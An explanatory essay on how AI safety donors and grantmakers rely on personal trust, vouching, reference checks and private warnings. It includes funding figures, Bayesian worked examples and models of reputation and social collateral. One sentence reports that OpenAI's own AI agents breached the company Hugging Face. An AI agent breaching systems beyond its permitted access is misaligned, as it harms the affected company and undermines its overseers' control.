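# Personal trust and vouching as due diligence in AI safety giving

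## Why AI safety donors rely on people they know

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Donations pay for a large part of its research, policy work and training. Many donors decide whom to fund by asking someone they trust, following researchers they respect, or backing people they already know. This is their due diligence, meaning whatever they do before giving to find out whether a grantee is honest, able and worth funding.

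An endorser is someone the donor trusts who vouches for a person or project, which means saying that it is sound. A donor's trust network is the group of people whose judgement the donor relies on, either directly or through others in the group. A grantmaker chooses grants with other people's money, usually as a paid job at a foundation or fund.

### Where the money comes from

Most AI safety funding comes from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, all donors together gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient privately gave the 2025 figure to 80,000 Hours, and is also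 the charity's main funder.

Some of this money funds sizeable organisations. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million Coefficient grant, was one of two outside groups OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's own AI agents breached the company Hugging Face (Stan, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). Donations also support the evaluation group METR, whose chart of the tasks AI can complete is among the field's best-known work, and they supported the campaign that stopped a US moratorium on state AI laws. Many grants are much smaller and go to individuals, to cover a research project or the months it takes to change careers.

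Several smaller funders operate alongside Coefficient. Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation advise wealthy donors. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund take donations from the public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and a sister programme, Lightspeed Grants, have distributed over $100 million using software from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. Some individuals give directly to projects. On AISafety.info, an introductory website, a donor named Søren Elverlin describes funding several small projects after taking time to understand what each person wanted to do.

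The newest donors work at AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. About half its staff take part in a scheme for pledging shares to charity, Canelakes reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), and the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. The news site TechCrunch estimated the pledges at about $23 billion and the match at roughly $53 billion, at a share price of $95. The money is for all causes, from malaria to animal welfare, and nobody knows how much will reach AI safety. Little of it can be donated yet, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

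Two larger pools of money are even less certain. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the company's filing describes those pledges as voluntary and revocable. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation holds 26% of the company, a stake that Olson (2026) valued at about $130 billion in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American giving of all kinds. A few per cent of that would equal everything Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety in 2026. The money could also shrink quickly. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the established funders' fortunes also depend heavily on AI, so a crash in AI shares would hit old and new donors together.

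### Too few people to read the proposals

In March 2026, a former Coefficient grantmaker estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 with programme heads and advisers included. He spent about twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Coefficient's planned $1 billion alone, divided among 30 to 60 people, comes to between $17 million and $33 million each. Even with twice as many people, the ratio of money to staff would be unusual. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

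One call for proposals can bring in 500 projects. Even at ten hours each to read the plan, question the applicant and write up a decision, reviewing them all would occupy one person for about two and a half years. A call to someone who has worked with the applicant takes half an hour. Coefficient's grantmakers routinely report that they could give more if they had more staff, and some plausible proposals have been rejected or delayed because nobody had time to look at them properly.

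Most of the people who describe this shortage are trying to recruit grantmakers, which is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of the more dramatic accounts. But the complaint is much older than the current surge in funding. It goes back to an argument within effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, and from which much of AI safety philanthropy grew.

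In 2018, members of the movement's online forum discussed why two of its funding schemes, EA Grants and EA Funds, paid out so little. One member defended trust networks by pointing to start-up investing. He said that Y Combinator, the start-up investor, reported finding most of its best companies through personal recommendation, and that leading venture capitalists advised founders to come with an introduction from someone the investor trusted. Another participant replied that a good trust network would make it even harder to explain why EA Funds had allocated so little. One suggestion in the thread was that funders should rely more on the network by staying in constant contact with the community, spending five hours talking through a project with the person behind it, working out how far to trust that person, and then handing over the money.

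A 2019 post on the same forum called the problem a vetting constraint, a term still in use. It suggested that new organisations went unfunded either because grantmakers thought they were not good enough or because grantmakers had no time to find out and so chose established names. The author suspected some of both and gave two examples. One start-up reached the interview stage, then learned that the funder lacked the expertise to judge its plan and so relied on the strength of its references. Another approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision several times and said it lacked the capacity to review the application.

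A manager of one of the movement's funds, which backed community-building and fundraising projects, disagreed. All the fund's earlier grantees had come through its managers' personal network. When the fund held an open round, it received fewer applications than expected, and the managers funded about a quarter of them and had time to spare. He thought the shortage was of projects and of people to mentor them, and he still thought so a year later.

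Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that a lack of grantmakers had held back its giving in that area. But he said that when his team looked for the opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. Both shortages push funders to rely on people they know, who can help them sort through too many applications or find more good ones.

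### What the money achieves is hard to see

More staff would not remove the reliance on personal judgement, because donors have little else to go on. In global health, by contrast, a donor who wants to fight malaria can follow GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has spent nearly two decades analysing which programmes work and how much good each dollar does. Coefficient itself defers to GiveWell. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, describes the recommendations as the gold standard in the area, and Coefficient has committed $4.5 billion to them over three years.

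AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell, because the results of its grants are much harder to measure. Researchers can count malaria cases in villages that received bed nets and compare them with cases in villages that did not. AI safety donors hope to prevent a catastrophe that might otherwise happen at an unknown date, and there is no second world without their grants to compare with this one. If things go well, nobody can say which grant was responsible, or whether any was. Coefficient holds its global health and wellbeing grants to a numerical bar, under which each dollar should help people at least 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It does not apply that multiplier to AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers mostly use rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with peers and the results of similar grants, and keep calculation for smaller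 questions such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will pass.

Donors also can't learn much from individual successes and failures. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, in *Our grantmaking process*, compares itself to a venture capital firm that backs many start-ups and expects a few to pay for the rest. A funder with that strategy should have plenty of failures, so a failed grant is weak evidence of bad judgement. Early signs can also understate how well a grant will turn out. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students were running on the side, and the first cohort under the name MATS had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. In 2019 a donor could see little more than the idea and the people.

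Insiders do not always agree on whether a project helps or harms. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted grants that had backfired, such as advocacy that provoked a political reaction or weak research that discredited a promising approach. One person in the field, advising a prospective donor on a forum, thought many of the field's activities were likely to have the opposite of their intended effect, and knew of nobody he would trust to give away his money without his oversight. Lightcone Commons, a grants platform run by Lightcone Infrastructure, says that very few reliable signals separate good grants from bad, and that even fewer are hard to fake. Its solution is to pay evaluators with strong reputations and let donors defer to them. The platform takes a percentage of the grants it distributes, so it has a financial interest in donors accepting this view, though the view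 seems right.

Grantmakers rely on their judgement of people because they can find evidence about people. They have to ask how much good a project would do if it were run well, and whether these applicants will run it well. The first question may stay a matter of opinion for decades, but the applicants' former colleagues know whether they finish what they start and how they treat their staff. These colleagues may know things that applicants would leave out of a proposal. In a composite case that 80,000 Hours drew from real ones, an applicant's last project collapsed because he or she screamed at subordinates, and the applicant has since had anger management training.

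Insiders can also explain why a project still lacks money. A donor who finds an attractive proposal without a funder cannot tell whether funders overlooked it or looked closely and declined. This problem is called adverse selection, because projects still seeking money tend to include those that better-informed funders turned down. Someone who knows the funders can often find out whether they considered the project. But a former colleague of the applicant usually cannot say how valuable the project is, and a donor who hears that the applicant is brilliant may easily conclude that the project is valuable too.

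### Acquaintance, vouching and reputation

Donors who say they rely on trust may be doing any of three different things. The most direct is funding someone they know. The man who defended trust networks in 2018 had received an EA Grant the year before. He thought he got it mainly because the Centre for Effective Altruism, which made the grant, already knew him as the organiser of a successful conference. The Centre had seen his work, so it did not need anyone to vouch for him.

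One advantage of relying on a vouch is that the donor can question the person who gave it, and that person can change their mind. In the comments on *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, a long post in which a donor ranked AI safety organisations, one reader said his own beliefs about them were largely based on deference and ran roughly opposite to the post's ranking. He thought some of the criticisms were probably true and important, and planned either to think harder for himself or to raise them with the people he deferred to.

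Donors who rely on community reputation are acting on what people in general seem to think, and they may be unable to find anyone to question. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* originally treated the list of organisations whose donations the Survival and Flourishing Fund was matching as a sign of which ones the fund most wanted people to support. An employee of one of those organisations explained that applicants choose whether to take part of their grant as matching money, and that doing so gives them more weight in the fund's allocation procedure. The list therefore reflected what each applicant thought best for its fundraising. The post was corrected, but anyone who had already repeated the claim would have been passing on an endorsement the fund had not made.

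Advice to donors treats reliance on others as normal. The *Donation guide*, last updated in June 2025, recommends a fund or a donor lottery, in which the winner decides where a larger pot goes, to people with less than an hour to spare. For those with an hour or more, the options include delegating to "someone in your network" whose opinion on AI safety the donor trusts. The guide also mentions regrantors, individuals who are given a budget to donate at their discretion. Choosing a fund involves a similar judgement about people. Robin Green, another donor on AISafety.info, had a full-time job and no expertise in the subject. He read about the people who ran the Long-Term Future Fund, found their decisions reasonable and gave through the fund.

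All of this advice depends on the donor having a network worth asking, and it puts applicants whom nobody in that network knows at a disadvantage. Many of the newly rich donors do have such a network. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) quotes Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, as writing that many of the company's employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community". So their friends include people who run the charities, work for the funders or might apply for a grant. Donors without such friends hear from lawyers, financial advisers and colleagues, and some give to the first credible organisation with a compelling pitch, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

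Coefficient is an obvious place for either kind of donor to turn, and it invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. It has also publicly asked for more funders in AI safety, to correct its blind spots and make bets it would not. Transformer, which Coefficient also funds, observed that new donors can only do this if they do not leave their decisions to Coefficient.

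## How much a recommendation should change a donor's mind

A donor who asks someone about a project must decide how much to believe the answer. Most people judge this by feel, but probability theory offers a way to calculate it. Although nobody knows the right numbers for a real endorser, an invented example is enough to show which facts about her matter most.

### One vouch

Suppose one project in ten is good, meaning it clears the donor's bar, and the rest are bad. An endorser who has looked at all of them vouches for 60% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 projects, she vouches for 6 of the 10 good ones and 9 of the 90 bad ones. Six of her 15 vouches are for good projects, so a project with her vouch has a 40% chance of being good.

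Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to adjust. It works with odds, so a 10% chance becomes 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier a vouch is for a good project than for a bad one, which here is 60% divided by 10%, or 6. The rule is:

odds after the vouch = odds before the vouch × likelihood ratio

Multiplying 1 to 9 by 6 gives 6 to 9, which is 40% again.

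The vouch has raised the chance that the project is good from 10% to 40%, so the project is still more likely to be bad. A donor who concludes that it is probably good because this endorser recognises most good projects has overlooked how many bad projects there are. For the same reason, how often she vouches for bad projects matters more than how often she recognises good ones, and an endorser who likes nearly everything is of little use. If she vouched for 90% of good projects instead of 60%, she would be 9 times as likely to vouch for a good project as for a bad one, and the chance would rise to 50%. If she instead halved her mistakes, vouching for only 5% of bad projects, she would be 12 times as likely, and the chance would rise to 57%.

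The starting odds matter too. Because of adverse selection, donors should assign a lower starting chance to a project that several well-informed funders have turned down. If that chance is 5%, the same vouch raises it only to 24%.

Whether 40% is enough depends on what else the donor could do with the money. If a good project is worth three times the donor's next-best option and a bad one is worth nothing, the donor should fund anything with a better than one-in-three chance of being good, so this vouch is just enough. The donor could also use vouches to decide what to read. In a round of 500 proposals, reading only the 75 that this endorser vouches for would cut the reading by 85% and still find 30 of the 50 good projects. The other 20 would go unread, and if the endorser tends to overlook a particular sort of applicant, those applicants would lose out in every round.

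Suppose the applicant is her friend, and that she vouches for 30% of her friends' bad projects and 60% of their good ones. The ratio drops to 2 and the chance to 18%, well short of one in three. She could do this without lying, just by giving friends the benefit of the doubt. It would take evidence to know how much people favour their friends, and whether knowing them better makes up for it, but in this example it is clearly worth asking whether she and the applicant are close.

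Often the donor has never seen the endorser's judgement at work and only knows that other people rate it. Some endorsers known at second hand will vouch without much regard to quality. Suppose there is a 30% chance that this one does, and that if so she vouches for 35% of all projects, good or bad. The donor then has to average over the two possibilities:

- For a good project, the chance of a vouch is 70% × 60% + 30% × 35% = 52.5%.
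- For a bad project, it is 70% × 10% + 30% × 35% = 17.5%.

The ratio is now 3 and the project's chance is 25%. A modest doubt about the endorser has halved the ratio, because a careless endorser vouches for so many bad projects. The vouch should also make the donor more suspicious of the endorser. A careful endorser vouches for only 15% of all the projects she sees and a careless one for 35%, so after a vouch the donor should raise his estimate of the chance that she is careless from 30% to 50%. A record of how her earlier recommendations turned out would help a lot, but nobody has kept one.

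### A second vouch

If a second person joins the careful endorser in vouching for the project, and he is just as careful and made up his own mind, the donor can multiply the odds by 6 again. The odds rise from 6:9 to 36:9, or 4 to 1, which gives the project an 80% chance of being good. Independence here means that, among good projects, he is no more likely to vouch when the first endorser has vouched than when she has not, and that the same holds among bad projects.

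If a second recommender vouches for every project the first one does, then once the first has vouched, the second will too, whether the project is good or bad. The likelihood ratio for the second vouch is therefore 1, and the chance that the project is good stays at 40%.

Real endorsers usually fall somewhere between repeating another person's opinion and forming their own. Suppose he repeats her opinion half the time and forms his own the other half. Once she has vouched, he will vouch for a good project with probability 50% + 50% × 60% = 80%, and for a bad one with probability 50% + 50% × 10% = 55%. The ratio of the two is about 1.45, which raises the chance that the project is good from 40% to 49%. A second vouch can therefore raise that chance by anywhere from 0 to 40 percentage points, depending on how the second person formed his opinion.

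A donor cannot work out from the two opinions alone how much a recommendation should change their mind. The forum essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives the example of one piece of evidence that would make a claim 90% likely and another that would make it 9% likely. No one can calculate the probability given both without knowing how they are related. Donors can make a related mistake by counting a paper twice, once when they read and admire it and again when an endorser is enthusiastic because of it.

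Endorsers can also be dependent without having spoken to each other. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* argues that the weight of experts' agreement depends on whether one should have expected it. If their agreement was certain in advance, twenty experts count for no more than one. Two researchers who trained under the same supervisor and share a research agenda may reliably like the same projects, and a donor who could have predicted the second opinion from the first learns little from hearing it.

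Philosophers disagree about whether an opinion that depends entirely on someone else's can add anything. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued against simply counting how many people hold each view, on the principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting is often a bad idea but denies that the principle holds in general. The example of the endorser known at second hand shows how it can fail. Suppose a colleague of hers repeats her vouch. He knows nothing about the project, but he has worked with her for years and repeats her opinions only because he knows she is careful. His agreement removes the donor's doubt about her, which raises the ratio from 3 back to 6 and the project's chance from 25% to 40%.

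### When silence counts

A well-connected person's silence about a project is evidence against it if she looked at it and chose not to vouch. If she passes over 40% of good projects and 90% of bad ones, the likelihood ratio for her silence is 4/9, which lowers the chance that the project is good from 10% to just under 5%.

But if she comes across only one project in twenty, she would almost certainly have been silent whatever the project's quality, so the chance falls only to 9.8%. The donor therefore learns almost nothing from her silence, and a donor who treats it as a bad sign is penalising the applicant for being unknown to her.

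A vouch is equally strong evidence when the endorser knows only a few projects. If she comes across one project in twenty, she vouches for 3% of all good projects and 0.5% of all bad ones, so a good project is still six times as likely as a bad one to get her vouch. A donor can therefore take a vouch from someone with a small circle as seriously as one from someone who knows the whole field, provided they are equally careful. But before drawing conclusions from a missing vouch, the donor should ask whether the endorser would have known about the project. This matters most for newcomers and people working far from the main research centres.

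### Why believe talk that costs nothing?

So far we have treated the endorser's habits as fixed. But she loses nothing by saying that a project is sound, and if she would say it about any project, the likelihood ratio is 1. Economists call this cheap talk. It can work in a single conversation if both people want the same thing, since an endorser who wants the donor's money to do good has no reason to mislead. It can also fail completely. Morris (2001) explains in *Political Correctness* that if listeners ignore an adviser, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and the listeners are then right to ignore her.

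Donors rarely know for certain what an endorser wants. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models repeated dealings between a listener and an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed to the listener's. After each round the listener finds out whether the advice was true. An enemy who lies gains something now, but the listener will stop believing her. She therefore has a reason to act like a friend for a while to build credibility, and at some point she uses it to deceive the listener. Until then, her advice is useful.

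Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, work through a similar game about appointments. In each of five rounds, a board chooses between a safe candidate, who is worth 0.5 to it, and an abler one, who is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the other one. The board thinks the abler candidate has a one-in-three chance of sharing its preference. It would choose the safe candidate for a single appointment, but with five rounds it hires the abler one straight away. If he disagrees with the board, he still follows its policy for the first three rounds to keep the job, follows it half the time in the fourth, and does what he likes in the fifth if he still has the job. The board gets about 4.2 in total on average, against 2.5 from always choosing the safe candidate.

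In the first three rounds, candidates behave well whether or not they share the board's aims. Good behaviour therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance that the candidate shares the board's aims stays at one in three. It rises to a half only if he behaves well in the fourth round, when a candidate with other aims might have behaved badly.

An endorser who has honestly recommended twenty small grants has helped the donor, but her record is weaker evidence of what she will say when a close friend applies for $5 million, or when she is about to leave the field and no longer needs the donor's trust. The small grants may not have given her enough reason to lie to show whether she would stay honest under greater temptation.

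Some experimental evidence suggests that people protect their credibility. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) set up joint ventures in which a leader knew more than the followers about the likely returns and often had more to gain from investment. Leaders held back from advising followers to invest, even when the advice might have paid off, to manage their credibility.

In Sobel's model, though, the listener always discovers a lie. That is a big assumption for AI safety, where donors often cannot tell even years later whether a grant helped. In an experiment on financial markets, Villeval and her co-authors let people choose between lies that the other side could later detect and lies that the liar could deny. When reputation was at stake, people switched to the deniable lies. A donor can check whether an applicant finished his last project, but would struggle to show that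 the applicant lacked "excellent research taste". An endorser who cares about her reputation has more reason to be accurate about claims that donors can check, so donors should probably give those claims more weight.

Concern for reputation can also make honest people hide what they believe. Morris extends Sobel's model to an adviser who shares the listener's aims but knows that the listener suspects her of favouring one option. Recommending that option lowers her standing even if the advice proves right, because a biased adviser would recommend it more often. If she cares enough about being believed in future, she will sometimes advise against the option when she believes in it, and in the extreme case her advice carries no information.

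An endorser whose friend has a good project is in much the same position. Suppose she is so anxious about looking partial that she vouches for her friends' projects half as often as she otherwise would, endorsing 30% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. The ratio between these rates is still 6, so her vouch is as strong as before. But if she doesn't vouch for a friend's project, the chance that it is good is nearly 8%, when it would have been below 5% if she hadn't held back.

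### Relationships as collateral

If an endorser and a donor are friends or colleagues, a bad recommendation could damage their relationship as well as the donor's confidence in the endorser's advice. *Trust and Social Collateral* (Karlan, Mobius and colleagues, 2009) treats relationships as something people can borrow against, much as a homeowner borrows against a house.

In one story, a Norwegian shipowner's ship was stuck in an Amsterdam yard until he paid £200,000 in cash. He could not get the money there in time, so he rang a banker in London, who asked a bank in Amsterdam to pay. The Amsterdam bank had no relationship with the shipowner, but it had one with the London banker, who had one with the shipowner. Both relationships would have suffered if the shipowner had not repaid the money.

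In the model, a borrower wants something valuable, such as a car, from a lender, and no court can enforce the loan. Each relationship has a value to the people in it. The borrower proposes a set of promises about who will pay whom if he keeps the car, and everyone involved has to agree. If he keeps it, each person who made a promise either pays the promised amount or loses the friendship with the person they owe. Nobody will pay more to keep a friendship than it is worth, so a friendship worth 3 can back a promise of up to 3.

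Suppose a borrower wants to borrow a car from a lender he does not know, but they have two friends in common, Ursula and Victor. The borrower's friendship with Ursula is worth 3, and Ursula's with the lender is worth 4. The borrower's friendship with Victor is worth 2, and Victor's with the lender is worth 1. If the borrower keeps the car, he will pay Ursula at most 3. She would pass on up to 4 to keep the lender's friendship, so the lender can count on 3 through her. Victor would collect up to 2 but pass on only 1. The lender can therefore safely lend a car worth 3 + 1 = 4.

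In general, the limit is what mathematicians call the maximum flow. If each relationship were a pipe whose capacity was its value, the limit would be the amount of water that could flow from the borrower to the lender. Each route carries only as much as its narrowest pipe. If Ursula's friendship with the lender grew to 10, the limit would still be 4. If Victor's friendship with the lender grew from 1 to 2, the limit would rise to 5.

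The lender should not go above the limit because the borrower and Victor could then gain by keeping the car. If the car is worth 5, they could share that value and lose only 4, since the borrower would lose Ursula's friendship, worth 3, and Victor would lose the lender's, worth 1. A borrower's cousin who has no connection with the lender makes a poor guarantor for the same reason. He and the borrower can split the money, however furious he promises to be if the borrower defaults.

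Karlan and colleagues apply this to job references, which are close to vouches for a grant. A weak candidate might win over his referees with favours or by being nice to them, and would put in as much effort as the job is worth to him. Their recommendation is therefore credible only if they stand to lose more with the employer than the job is worth to the candidate. What they might lose with the candidate no longer counts, so Ursula and Victor can together back a recommendation for a job worth up to 4 + 1 = 5 to him. In AI safety, grants can grow much faster than friendships, and this result suggests that a friendship strong enough to keep someone honest about a $10,000 grant may not be enough for a $1 million one.

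In the model, the best kind of network depends on how much is at stake. Someone with four relationships of equal value could know four people who don't know one another and borrow a little from each, or have two routes to each of two people and borrow twice as much from either. Tight networks are therefore better for valuable transactions, such as diamond trades among New York dealers who share family and religious ties, while loose ones are better for small favours such as information. A donor who relies on a tight network gets endorsers with more to lose, but they also talk to each other constantly, so a second vouch is more likely to repeat the first.

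Karlan and colleagues tested the model on 254 informal loans in two poor neighbourhoods of Lima, using the time people spent together to measure the strength of their relationships. An additional strong route to a lender made someone 2.7 times as likely to borrow from that person, while weak routes made little difference. Routes through a mutual friend mattered almost as much as direct ones. The results are consistent with a route's value depending on its weakest link, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that it depends on the average strength of the links. Some people may also have spent more time together because of the loan. The loans averaged about $23, far less than a research grant.

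Several of the model's assumptions fail when the money is a gift. In the model, everyone can see whether the borrower returned the car, but a grantee has nothing to return. A project that finds nothing may still have been honest, competent work, so it is unclear when anyone should blame the endorser. Endorsers in AI safety also do not promise to compensate the donor. In the model, that promise can be an unspoken norm, but such a norm is unlikely to be strong in a field where funders expect many grants to fail. Finally, unlike a lender who risks his own car, a grantmaker risks other people's money and may be reluctant to fall out with a useful adviser over a failed grant.

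The model of job references also assumes that a candidate's friends know whether he is any good. An endorser in AI safety can be honest and still wrong, and the fear of losing a friend won't help her judge which research will matter.

The model is too pessimistic in leaving out morality and altruism. Many endorsers in AI safety care about the outcome as much as the donor does, and would give an honest answer even if no friendship depended on it. But it is hard for the donor to know which endorsers those are, particularly when the endorser is also friends with the applicant.

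## Reference checks, private warnings and rumours

A donor or grantmaker can run a reference check instead of waiting for someone to vouch for an applicant. They ask people who have dealt with the applicant, called referees, what the applicant was like to work with. Some referees give a warning rather than vouch for the applicant.

### Whom a grantmaker asks

At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, according to *Our grantmaking process*, one fund manager takes charge of each application, writes up its merits and drawbacks, and scores it from −5 to +5. The other managers can read the write-up and add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold of roughly 2.5 to 3. Reviewers then check points outside the managers' expertise, mainly charity law, and nearly every application passes this check. So if a former colleague doubts an applicant's honesty, a manager needs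 to hear about it before the scoring.

The easiest people to ask are the ones the researcher has named. Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) tell applicants for its AI safety grants that the form will ask for references. But applicants pick referees who like them, and a grantmaker can often learn more from someone the applicant did not pick. Adam Gleave, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, did this when David Krueger, a new member of the Cambridge faculty, asked for money for researchers and computers. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on 27 grants, Gleave describes speaking to a student already in the lab that Krueger was joining. The student confirmed that a shortage of computing power there wasted time and ruled out some experiments.

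Former colleagues can also tell a funder things that an application doesn't show. A paper's third author may have done months of the work or only made a few suggestions, and the other authors know which. They know whether he told them promptly when an experiment failed, and whether they would work with him again.

Sometimes the best-informed person already works for the fund. One applicant in the same round had a doctorate in distributed computing. Gleave did not know that field well enough to judge the applicant's papers, so he relied mainly on the applicant's recent writing about AI. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager at the fund, had been working with the applicant since the previous year and was mentoring him for about an hour a week. Hubinger stayed out of the vote and the final discussion. The fund granted $60,000, and Gleave counted the mentoring in the grant's favour.

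A reference call is worth making only if it is likely enough to change the decision. Suppose the grantmaker thinks the researcher's project has a 40% chance of being good, and will fund any project whose chance is above one in three. A referee named by the applicant would praise 95% of good applicants and 80% of bad ones. Praise would raise the chance only to 44%. Criticism would lower it to 14% and lead the grantmaker to reject the application, but the grantmaker will hear criticism only 14% of the time.

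Suppose the grantmaker also calls a former colleague whom the applicant did not name, and who would praise 80% of good applicants and 30% of bad ones. Praise raises the chance that the applicant is good to 64%, and criticism lowers it to 16%. This referee will be critical half the time, so the second call is more than three times as likely as the first to change the decision. The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold wherever applicants choose referees who praise nearly everyone. The drawback is that this colleague would also criticise one good applicant in five.

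Grantmakers have little time for such calls. A part-time manager at the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in 2022 that new grantmakers, including him, spend too long agonising over individual applications. He argued that extra deliberation won't change the outcome for good or bad applications, and that the decision matters little for most of those in between because they would do only modest good. He thought a long investigation made sense when a project might do either great good or great harm and more facts could settle which. FAR.AI is a research organisation with $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give away. It has so little capacity that, according to its *Grantmaking* page, it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record.

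### What the Long-Term Future Fund learned by asking

The same manager guessed that more than half of the fund's applications might be ruled out immediately because they gave no plausible account of how the project would improve the long-term future. He wrote that most of the other rejections happened because the managers doubted the applicants' general ability or thought them wrong for the particular project, or because the fund had vetted them poorly. A year later he wrote that the main reason for rejection was that the expected results did not justify the cost. The two statements are compatible if grantmakers often expect little from a project because of who would run it. But both are one person's impressions, and he gave no count.

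In August 2023 he described some of the cases behind these impressions, changing details and merging some of them to hide who was involved. He chose them partly to show what could go wrong, so they are not a fair sample of the fund's applicants.

In two cases the managers lacked the expertise to judge an academic's work. One academic proposed a promising-sounding line of research in a field that none of them knew, and the application claimed the work was new. The manager asked around until he found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said such work was common there. Another applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety from an academic perspective that few people in the field share. The manager found an acquaintance in that general area whom his colleagues could vouch for. The acquaintance did not know the applicant's subfield, but thought the published work lacked rigour by the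 usual standards of the discipline. This was weaker evidence than the scientist's answer, because an outsider to a subfield may misjudge what counts as rigour in it.

Vouching did not always help an applicant. One application had several endorsements from members of the community and used a lot of fashionable vocabulary, but after reading it carefully and discussing it, the managers still could not tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable.

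Other applicants had a record with the fund itself. One sounded clever and had a promising plan, but had produced nothing from an earlier research grant, not even a negative result, and had not explained why. Others had produced work the managers thought mediocre, and the managers preferred to spend the money elsewhere. This was perhaps the most common reason on the list. These records give established funders an advantage, because a new donor reading the same plan may not know there was an earlier grant to ask about.

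The most serious cases began with a warning. When the manager learned that another funder had rejected one applicant, he asked why and was told of serious problems with the project leader's professional competence, in a field where mistakes could do harm. In another case, a colleague passed on rumours about an applicant, and the manager investigated and decided he could not recommend the grant. He did not say what he found, but his examples of disqualifying findings included credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, harm to people at work and broken contracts.

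In one case, the manager noticed a few things in an applicant's history that bothered him. He had begun to look into them when he learned that another funder had already made the grant, apparently without the same checks. He later followed up and became fairly sure that nothing he had feared had happened. He offered the case as an example of how too much caution can do more harm than good. A cautious funder seldom learns of such mistakes, because a rejected project usually has no chance to prove the funder wrong, and this one came to light only because another funder had made the grant.

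Some donors relied on the fund's judgment without asking the fund. Several told one of its managers that they had paid for a project because they were confident the fund would support it and they could move faster than the fund. When he looked into these grants, he found that the fund had already rejected several of the projects, and he doubted that others would have met its standard.

### Why the reasons stay private

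These donors could have asked, but funders have reasons not to publish why they turned someone down. Some of their information came in confidence. Writing up a rejection takes time, and a large fund that criticises an unknown applicant can look like a bully. The manager also feared that other funders would repeat a subjective judgement as if it were settled, and that the risk of public criticism would deter good applicants. So the people with the most useful information share it privately, if at all, and mostly with people they already know.

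This makes adverse selection worse for newcomers. Even if they learn that other funders declined a project, they may not find out whether those funders had a good reason, misjudged the project or had different priorities.

Suppose there are 200 projects, of which 20 are good, and an established fund considers half of them, 10 good and 90 bad. Like the endorser in the earlier example, it backs 60% of the good ones it sees and 10% of the bad ones, so it funds 6 good projects and 9 bad ones. That leaves 185 projects without money, of which 14 are good, so a newcomer who picks one at random has about an 8% chance of a good project. The chance is 10% if the fund never saw the project and under 5% if the fund saw it and declined, so a project the fund never saw is about twice as likely to be good as one it declined. The newcomer can find out which it is with a one-line email, even if the fund will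 not explain its decision.

Applicants sometimes lack other funding for innocent reasons. In the Long-Term Future Fund report, Gleave explains that he is often reluctant to fund doctorates because governments, universities and supervisors already fund most strong candidates, so a disproportionate share of those who come to the fund have been rejected elsewhere. He made an exception for one applicant who was not a UK citizen and was ineligible for most British funding after Brexit. The deadlines for other funding would also have delayed him by a year. The applicant ended up with five offers, including ones from Oxford and Cambridge, and the fund gave him $250,000.

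Having many independent funders also raises the chance that a harmful project gets funded (the unilateralist's curse). If each of five funders has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, and they judge separately, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will fund it. But separate judgement also helps unusual projects. If each of the five has a 60% chance of missing an excellent but odd proposal, the chance that all of them miss it is only 8%. The fund manager acknowledged this, and thought that closely coordinated grantmakers might be more likely to make the same mistakes.

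### How much checking is worth its cost

A team member at Manifund, a platform where donors and regrantors fund projects, replied that the cases had persuaded him to consult other funders somewhat more often, but he doubted that Manifund should spend much on the problem. Like the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, he compared the work to investing in early-stage startups, where 99 failures are acceptable if the hundredth company is Facebook. A university has more reason to avoid bad admissions, because its reputation depends on its average student.

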